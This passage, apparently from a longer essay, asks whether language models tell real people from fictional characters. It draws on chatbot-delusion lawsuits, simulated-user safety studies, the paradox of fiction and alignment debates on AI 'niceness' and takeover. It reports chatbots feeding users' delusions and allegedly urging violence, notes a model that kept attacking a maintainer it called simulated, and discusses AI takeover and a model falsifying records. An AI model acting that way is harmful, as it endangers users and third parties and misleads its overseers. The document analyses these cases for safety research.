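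The hotline referrals make it less likely that the model treated Gavalas as a character throughout. Hoodline (2026) reports that the complaint itself says Gemini sometimes reminded him that it was an AI and suggested help, then returned to the fantasy. The model may have assessed separately for each reply whether a real person was in danger, and sometimes failed to recognise that one was. Alternatively, words about self-harm may have triggered a standard response that overrode the fiction for a single reply, much like the refusals about James Bond, before the story resumed. Or the model may have recognised that a real man was in danger and continued anyway, because its training favoured going along with him.

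An automatic flag shows that some system responded to a message, but not that the model writing the replies had recognised a person in danger. The complaint alleges that there were 38 flags for "sensitive" messages and that none led Google to intervene. It also alleges, in a passage that Fortune (2026) quotes, that "no self-harm detection was triggered".

The conversation also involved real people other than Gavalas. Gemini allegedly told him that his father was a foreign asset and that he should leave no witnesses when he intercepted a truck near Miami airport, though the truck never came. In a thriller, the father would be a villain and the witnesses would be extras. A model that classes a whole conversation as fiction can therefore fail to guard against harm to everyone the user mentions, as well as to the user.

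Character.AI lets users create fictional characters and talk to them, and Gupta and colleagues put its audience at more than 20 million people a month. Megan Garcia sued the company and Google after the suicide of her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III. Business Standard's *When AI chatbots become advisors, who is responsible when things go wrong?* summarises her claim that an emotionally intimate relationship with a chatbot contributed to his death. A model on such a service would be right to treat its own character as fictional, but it would still need to recognise that the person writing to that character is real.

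Both mistakes can occur in one conversation. CBS News' *She waited for a soulmate who never showed up* describes how Micky Small, a 54-year-old ChatGPT user in Los Angeles, went to a beach in April 2025 to meet a fellow writer called Aven, who never came. It presents her experience as an example of delusions involving ChatGPT. If the chatbot treated the conversation as a romance story, it presented an invented man as real and treated a real woman as the story's heroine. But it could also have had no settled interpretation and written whatever fitted the conversation so far.

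### A simulated user called Lee

Court cases provide fragments of conversations with one model at a time. *"AI Psychosis" in Context* (Nicholls, Hutto and colleagues, 2026) compared models by using the same conversation with each. One researcher played Lee, a depressed and withdrawn man who comes to believe that reality is a computer simulation. Over 116 turns with GPT-5.0 Instant, the chatbot took the name Anima, claimed to be developing consciousness and helped Lee collect evidence for his theory.

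The researchers then gave five other models test prompts, preceded by none of this conversation, its first 50 turns or all of it, with the chatbot's turns presented as the model's own. Human raters scored the replies for risk and safety. GPT-4o, Grok 4.1 Fast and Gemini 3 Pro showed high risk and low safety, while Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 Instant showed the reverse. With a longer history, the first group tended to do worse and the second tended to intervene more strongly.

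404 Media's *Researchers Simulated a Delusional User to Test Chatbot Safety* quotes some of the replies to Lee, the simulated user, whose delusion is that everyone lives inside a program. When Lee wanted help with a letter to his family, GPT-5.2 refused to present the delusion as literal truth and offered a letter that said he was frightened and not coping alone. Gemini warned him that his family might try to "fix" "the character of Lee". Gemini may have classed the user as a character, or it may only have been extending Lee's own vocabulary.

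Lee was in fact a fictional character, so a model that treated the conversation as fiction was correct about him, and the safer models gave an invented man the protection a real one should get. The researchers are still right to prefer the safer replies, because someone in a crisis could have written the same messages. The scores therefore do not measure how well a model distinguishes people from characters. A model could score well because it classified Lee as real, because it followed a rule about delusions, because it could not determine whether he was real and defaulted to caution, or because it detected a test.

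Poor scores are just as hard to interpret. A model might have treated the conversation as a game, or it might have recognised a vulnerable man and flattered him. Nicholls and colleagues also found replies aimed at reducing harm while staying within the delusion. A model could produce these if it wrongly judged that breaking off the story was more dangerous than continuing it.

Even when a model ends a conversation, its reason can be unclear. *How LLMs Respond to Escalating Delusions* (2026) tested 15 models with the same 30 messages from a simulated user sliding into psychosis. Claude Opus 4.1 ended the conversation instead of answering the last message. It may have done so to stop feeding a real man's delusion, or because it judged that the man wasn't real.

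Studies with simulated users also do not establish how models respond to real ones. *SimAI* (2026), which generates vulnerable users automatically, cautions that its results describe responses to simulated people rather than to patients. If a model can detect that a user is simulated, it may behave differently with a real patient.

### When the text does not settle it

Researchers who read real conversations, like the chatbot, have to judge whether users mean what they say. The coding rules in *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) count a message as delusional only if it appears to express genuine belief. They exclude jokes, hypotheticals, stories and games. They also exclude sexual role-play, unless the user explicitly endorses a delusion, such as that the chatbot is sentient.

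In one example that the rules count as genuine, a user says of a dead woman, "I've met her, actually her, twice since her death." The same sentence could open a ghost story. A researcher can look for clues in the rest of the log, including what the user wrote afterwards, but a chatbot has to reply before those later messages exist.

Sometimes the user may not know either. A person can start a role-play as a game and gradually come to believe it, with no single message marking the change. Gavalas's question, if the complaint reports it correctly, suggests that he was no longer sure himself. Caution is reasonable when this information is missing, even for a model that distinguishes characters from people perfectly well when the text allows it. The model can be cautious without treating the character as real, for example by writing Emma Bovary's last scene and also asking whether the user is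 safe.

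## Whose harm learned concern would track

Readers who know that Emma Bovary never lived can still feel sorry for her, but they don't try to pay her debts. In people, then, knowing that someone is fictional limits action much more than feeling. Models learned about concern from text that people wrote, which suggests that a model might also keep its concern for a character it marks as fictional, even if the mark limits how it acts.

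### Why readers pity characters

Philosophers call the puzzle about these feelings the paradox of fiction. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Emotional Responses to Fiction* sets out three claims that are each plausible but cannot all be true:

- People often have genuine emotions about fictional characters.
- They do not believe that these characters exist.
- People can have genuine emotions only about things that they believe to exist.

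Colin Radford raised the problem in 1975 and concluded that pity for characters is natural but incoherent. If a woman grieves for her sister, then learns her sister is alive, she has no reason to go on grieving. A reader of *Anna Karenina* knows from the first page that nobody died, but grieves anyway. Radford didn't think this needed correcting, because people are often incoherent in similar ways, such as when they cheer for a team on television.

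Kendall Walton rejected the first claim in 1978. In his account, a reader plays a game of make-believe with the novel as a prop, as a child pretends a baseball bat is a sword. A cinema-goer's heart may race when he sees a monster, but he doesn't believe he is in danger, so what he feels is not ordinary fear. Simulation theorists such as Gregory Currie similarly hold that the mind runs beliefs and emotions "offline", without causing the actions they normally would. An obvious objection is that the fear feels real, and that viewers don't notice themselves starting a game.

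Few philosophers reject the second claim, since a viewer who believed that zombies were approaching would be too frightened to admire the special effects. Peter Lamarque challenges the third with his thought theory, which holds, roughly, that the thought of a terrible event can produce a real emotion without belief that the event happened. *The fiction of paradox* rejects both Walton's theory and Lamarque's, and argues that readers' emotions are genuine and teach them emotional concepts. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Stacie Friend doubts that emotions about fiction differ in kind from emotions about real life, since some emotions about fiction motivate people and some about real life, such as admiration, may not.

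These philosophers disagree about what readers feel but largely agree about how they behave. In Radford's example, a theatre-goer is moved when Tybalt kills Mercutio in *Romeo and Juliet* but does not challenge Tybalt to a duel. This restraint takes time to develop. According to the psychologist Paul Harris, very young children can be overcome by fear of a film witch even though they know she isn't real, while older children and adults can usually control the fear. Knowing that someone is fictional and acting on that knowledge are therefore separate abilities in people, and may be in models too.

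It is less clear whether knowing that a story is fiction also changes moral judgement. *Does believing something to be fiction allow a form of moral licencing or a 'fictive pass' in understanding others' actions?* tested whether people judge wrongdoers more sympathetically when they believe the story is fiction, and found only hints of an effect.

### How people remember that something was fiction

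People also absorb facts from stories they know are fiction. Gerrig and Prentice (1991), in *The Representation of Fictional Information*, introduced invented facts through short stories. In their first experiment, these facts affected readers' judgements about the real world. In the second, readers kept the facts partly separate from their other knowledge. Gerrig and Prentice conclude that readers form hybrid representations.

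*Fiction as Autobiography* (Yang, 2021) describes later examples. People who had read a story that called the Atlantic the largest ocean were more likely to repeat the error in a general knowledge test, even when they knew the right answer. Prisoners in Belgium told researchers that American films and television had shaped what they expected of prison. They knew the films were fictional and showed another country's system, but they had no better source. In Yang's own experiments, memories of fiction were on average less vivid than memories of lived events, but the two differed only in degree.

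Getting an ocean's size wrong is very different from believing that a fictional character is real, which people rarely do. In *Memory of Fictional Information*, Gander, Szita and colleagues (2023) propose three mechanisms that prevent this belief. Each has a rough counterpart in the research on language models.

| Mechanism in people | Example | When it fails | Closest counterpart in models |
|---|---|---|---|
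| Reasoning from content | Brooms cannot fly, so this didn't happen | The fiction is realistic | Vectors that separate possible from impossible events |
| Recalling the source | Hogwarts comes from the Harry Potter books | The person forgets the source, or it mixes fact and fiction | Clues about which documents belong together |
| A direct link to the concept of fiction | Santa Claus is made up | The link is weak or never formed | A stored mark, learned from sentences such as "Harry Potter is a fictional wizard" |

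The direct link explains cases that the other two mechanisms cannot. For example, a man who looks like Santa Claus could exist, and most adults do not remember how they learned that Santa isn't real. The three mechanisms are a proposal, which Gander and colleagues suggest testing by teaching people facts and fictions from several sources, then asking them where each item came from and whether it was fictional. If the direct link exists, people should often remember that something was fictional after forgetting its source.

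None of the three would help a listener decide whether "my neighbour Anna" exists. A broken wrist is realistic, the source is the speaker, and the listener has never heard of Anna. Gander and colleagues hold that in such cases people assume information is factual unless something indicates otherwise. A model with the same default would treat Anna as real, but Qwen3-8B seemed to have the opposite default in the cloze test, where it classed unfamiliar invented names as fictional. If this default affected how a model treated people, its mistakes would mostly harm real people it had never read about.

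### Real and fictional people in the brain

Brain imaging may be a more direct way to look for a reality mark in people. In 2008, Anna Abraham and colleagues compared brain responses to sentences about real people, such as George Bush, and fictional ones, such as Cinderella. The sentences about real people produced more activity in the anterior medial prefrontal cortex and the posterior cingulate cortex, which are also active when people think about themselves and remember their own lives. Gander and colleagues point out that participants may have pictured a realistic face for Bush and a cartoon for Cinderella, which could confound the result.

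Abraham and von Cramon (2009), in *Reality = Relevance?*, added a third group, people the participants knew personally. They scanned 19 adults who read sentences about ten of their own friends or relatives, ten famous people and ten fictional characters. In each sentence, somebody thought about or interacted with one of these people, and the participant judged whether this was possible. For example, it is possible to dream about Cinderella but not to have dinner with her.

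Activity in the two regions was highest for friends and relatives, lower for famous people and lowest for fictional characters. A participant's mother and George Bush are equally real, so a signal that tracked only existence would not differ between them. Abraham and von Cramon conclude that the regions respond to personal relevance. They suggest that real people feel more real because we have more varied associations with them, and that a devoted gamer might show more activity for their online character than for a talk-show host. *The World According to Me* notes that even a favourite coffee mug can be personally relevant. A signal that appears to separate real from fictional people may track something else, as with fame in the probes on models.

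The hippocampal formation, which is involved in memory for events, is a better candidate. It was about equally active for friends and famous people and less active for characters, the pattern a reality mark should produce. But Abraham and von Cramon attribute this difference to people remembering more events that involve real people. Participants were also slower and less accurate on the sentences about characters, so task difficulty could have contributed. The experiment did not measure concern, so it cannot show whether people care less about those who produce less activity.

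### The argument from kindness

Some writers on AI expect a system trained on human text to keep a little human kindness. *What are the best arguments for/against AIs being slightly 'nice'?* attributes to the alignment researcher Paul Christiano the view that "it seems pretty plausible that AI will be at least somewhat 'nice'", as humans are to animals.

Christiano observes that humans, the only highly intelligent minds known so far, care slightly about creatures too weak to reward or threaten them. He estimates that humanity would use well over a millionth of its resources to protect them. Models might also be kind because they learn to imitate kind people and because training rewards them for at least appearing kind. Very little kindness might be enough, since a powerful AI could leave people alone and give up little by doing so.

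He does not regard this as a guarantee, and put the chance that an AI takeover would kill billions of people at about 50%. *1/trillion kindness seems to directly imply a small utopia where existing humans get to live out long and happy lives* lists reasons an AI that cared slightly about people might still kill them, including conflict during the takeover and the possibility that keeping them alive would take more resources than expected.

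Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares reply that an AI would have to care about people in exactly the right way. In *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, part of the online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they describe distorted forms of caring. One AI grants every wish, including somebody's wish for the end of humanity. Another counts nearly all life forms equally and builds a paradise for nematode worms. A third preserves humans but edits them to suit its other preferences, much as humans might edit painful parasites out of nature. This is a proxy objection, because each AI cares about something that ordinarily resembles human welfare but leads to a very different future once the AI has the power to pursue it.

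In an exchange with Soares, Christiano answered that ordinary kindness corrects such errors, because someone who wants to help a creature will try something else if it strongly objects. Soares replied that the creature might accept each step and still end up somewhere it would have rejected at the start. But the exchange moved Soares slightly towards thinking that an AI might keep humans and alter them instead of killing them.

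Neither side discusses fictional people in these texts. Christiano comes close when he defines kindness as caring about "whatever weak agents happen to actually exist". He contrasts caring about actual cows with liking how cows look, a preference that better-designed cow-shaped objects might satisfy more fully. His definition therefore excludes fictional characters, but he does not argue that a model trained on novels and news would learn kindness with the same limit.

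On the other side, Soares considers substitutes for people in *But why would the AI kill us?* He compares humans with horses, which some people kept after cars replaced them because they liked having them around. An AI would likewise spare humans if it preferred them to "whatever plethora of puppets it could build" from the same atoms. A fictional character would be easier to make than a puppet, since it needs only text. Characters would also defeat Christiano's safeguard, because an AI that asked a character whether it objected would be writing the answer itself.

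A model that is kind only to real people might still not be kind to all of them. A comment on *What are the best arguments for/against AIs being slightly 'nice'?* objects that human values range from Buddha's to Stalin's, so inheriting a little human kindness does not determine which humans would benefit. A model could learn to care only about some groups of people, as many humans do, and still recognise that everyone else exists.

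### Four possibilities

The effect of a reality mark on a model's concern for people would depend on whether the model has such a mark, whether its concern responds to the mark, and how often the mark is right.

| Possibility | Who would be protected | Who would be missed | What would favour it |
|---|---|---|---|
| No mark | Anyone described as hurt, real or fictional | Nobody on grounds of existence, though characters would compete with real people for help | No method separates characters from equally famous real people |
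| A mark that concern ignores | The same people | The same | Changing the mark changes the model's answers about who exists but not how it treats them |
| An accurate mark that lowers concern for the unreal | Real people, including private ones | Characters | The model treats people worse only when they are invented, whether or not anyone is checking |
| A mark that lowers concern but is often wrong | Real people it recognises as real, and convincing characters | Real people it takes to be invented | Treatment follows the model's judgement about who exists, even when that judgement is wrong |

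The cloze results are evidence that Qwen3-8B has some mark of fictionality, at least for famous characters. But it could have a stored mark for Sherlock Holmes and nothing equivalent for Anna. It might then discount Holmes's injuries and respond fully to hers, because nothing in the conversation marked her as invented.

Ignoring the mark that distinguishes characters from real people would be safe for real people, but a novelist would receive warnings meant for someone in danger, and an assistant with limited time might spend it on a character. Ignoring the mark would have one advantage over relying on an accurate one: it would protect users who describe their own troubles as a character's.

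This possibility is easy to confuse with caution, since a model that cares much less about characters may still offer a crisis number in case the user is in danger. To tell them apart, researchers would need cases where the model is confident that no real person is at risk. They would also need to measure emotion and action separately, because a model might show one without the other, as readers do.

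If a mark does lower concern, its overall accuracy can be a misleading measure of the danger. Suppose a model reads about 900 injured real people and 100 injured characters, and classifies 95% of each group correctly. It mistakes 45 real people for characters and recognises 95 characters as fictional. Nearly a third of the 140 whose injuries it discounts are therefore real. The share is so high because real people outnumber characters in this example, so a small error rate among them produces many mistakes.

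Holmes and Marie Curie would be safe from these mistakes, while private individuals and people with improbable lives would face more risk. A better mark might not have protected the maintainer whom Mythos 5 called simulated, since the model kept attacking in the replays even with notes that he was real.

### When a character would be enough

Emotion vectors taken from stories are also active in conversations presented as real, which raises the worry that a model's concern may respond to characters. If it does, a powerful AI could satisfy that concern by writing about contented characters and would have no need to look after real people.

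The conclusion does not follow from the response alone. A nurse may run to a patient because a loose sensor has set off the heart monitor. She has responded to a false signal, but this doesn't mean that a false signal would satisfy her. If the patient were dying, a normal reading from a faulty monitor would not satisfy her, though it would satisfy someone who cared about the reading itself.

The argument therefore also needs the premise that the AI aims at a representation of somebody doing well, whether or not that person exists. The proxy objection makes this premise worth taking seriously, because an AI that cared about people would behave like one that cared about descriptions of people, as long as the descriptions were accurate and hard to change. But this shows only that training could produce either AI, and we would expect emotion vectors to be active on stories in both cases.

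Replacing real people also requires that a character's welfare can make up for a real person's. Suppose that an AI tries to maximise

*U = R + fC*

where *R* is the number of real people doing well, *C* is the number of characters doing well, and *f* is the weight that the AI gives to a character. If keeping one real person well costs a million times as much as writing one contented character, the AI gets more *U* for its resources from characters whenever *f* is above one millionth. A mark that reduced concern for characters by 99.9% would leave *f* at 0.001, and characters would still be a thousand times better value. Under this formula, a mark that merely lowers concern gives real people almost no protection. Yudkowsky and Soares make a similar point about efficiency in *Will AI find us useful to keep around?*, where they argue that happy, healthy, free people are not the most efficient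 solution to almost any problem.

Human concern does not usually add up in this way. A reader who pities Anna Karenina does not think a new novel with a happy heroine would make up for her death, let alone for a neighbour's broken wrist, because the concern is for a particular person. Models might learn this from human text, since both novels and news describe people helping the person who is hurt. If they did, their concern could respond strongly to characters without characters becoming substitutes for real people.

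Researchers could test whether a model cares about a person or a description of that person by giving it a job in a simulated care home. A resident reports pain, and the model can either call a nurse, which takes many steps, or mark the resident as comfortable in the record. A model that cares about the resident should call the nurse even if nobody else will read the record. A model that changes the record may care only about the description, or it may just be taking the easier option. A version of the task about missing towels would help distinguish these explanations, since a model that falsified the towel records just as often would probably be taking the easier option in general.
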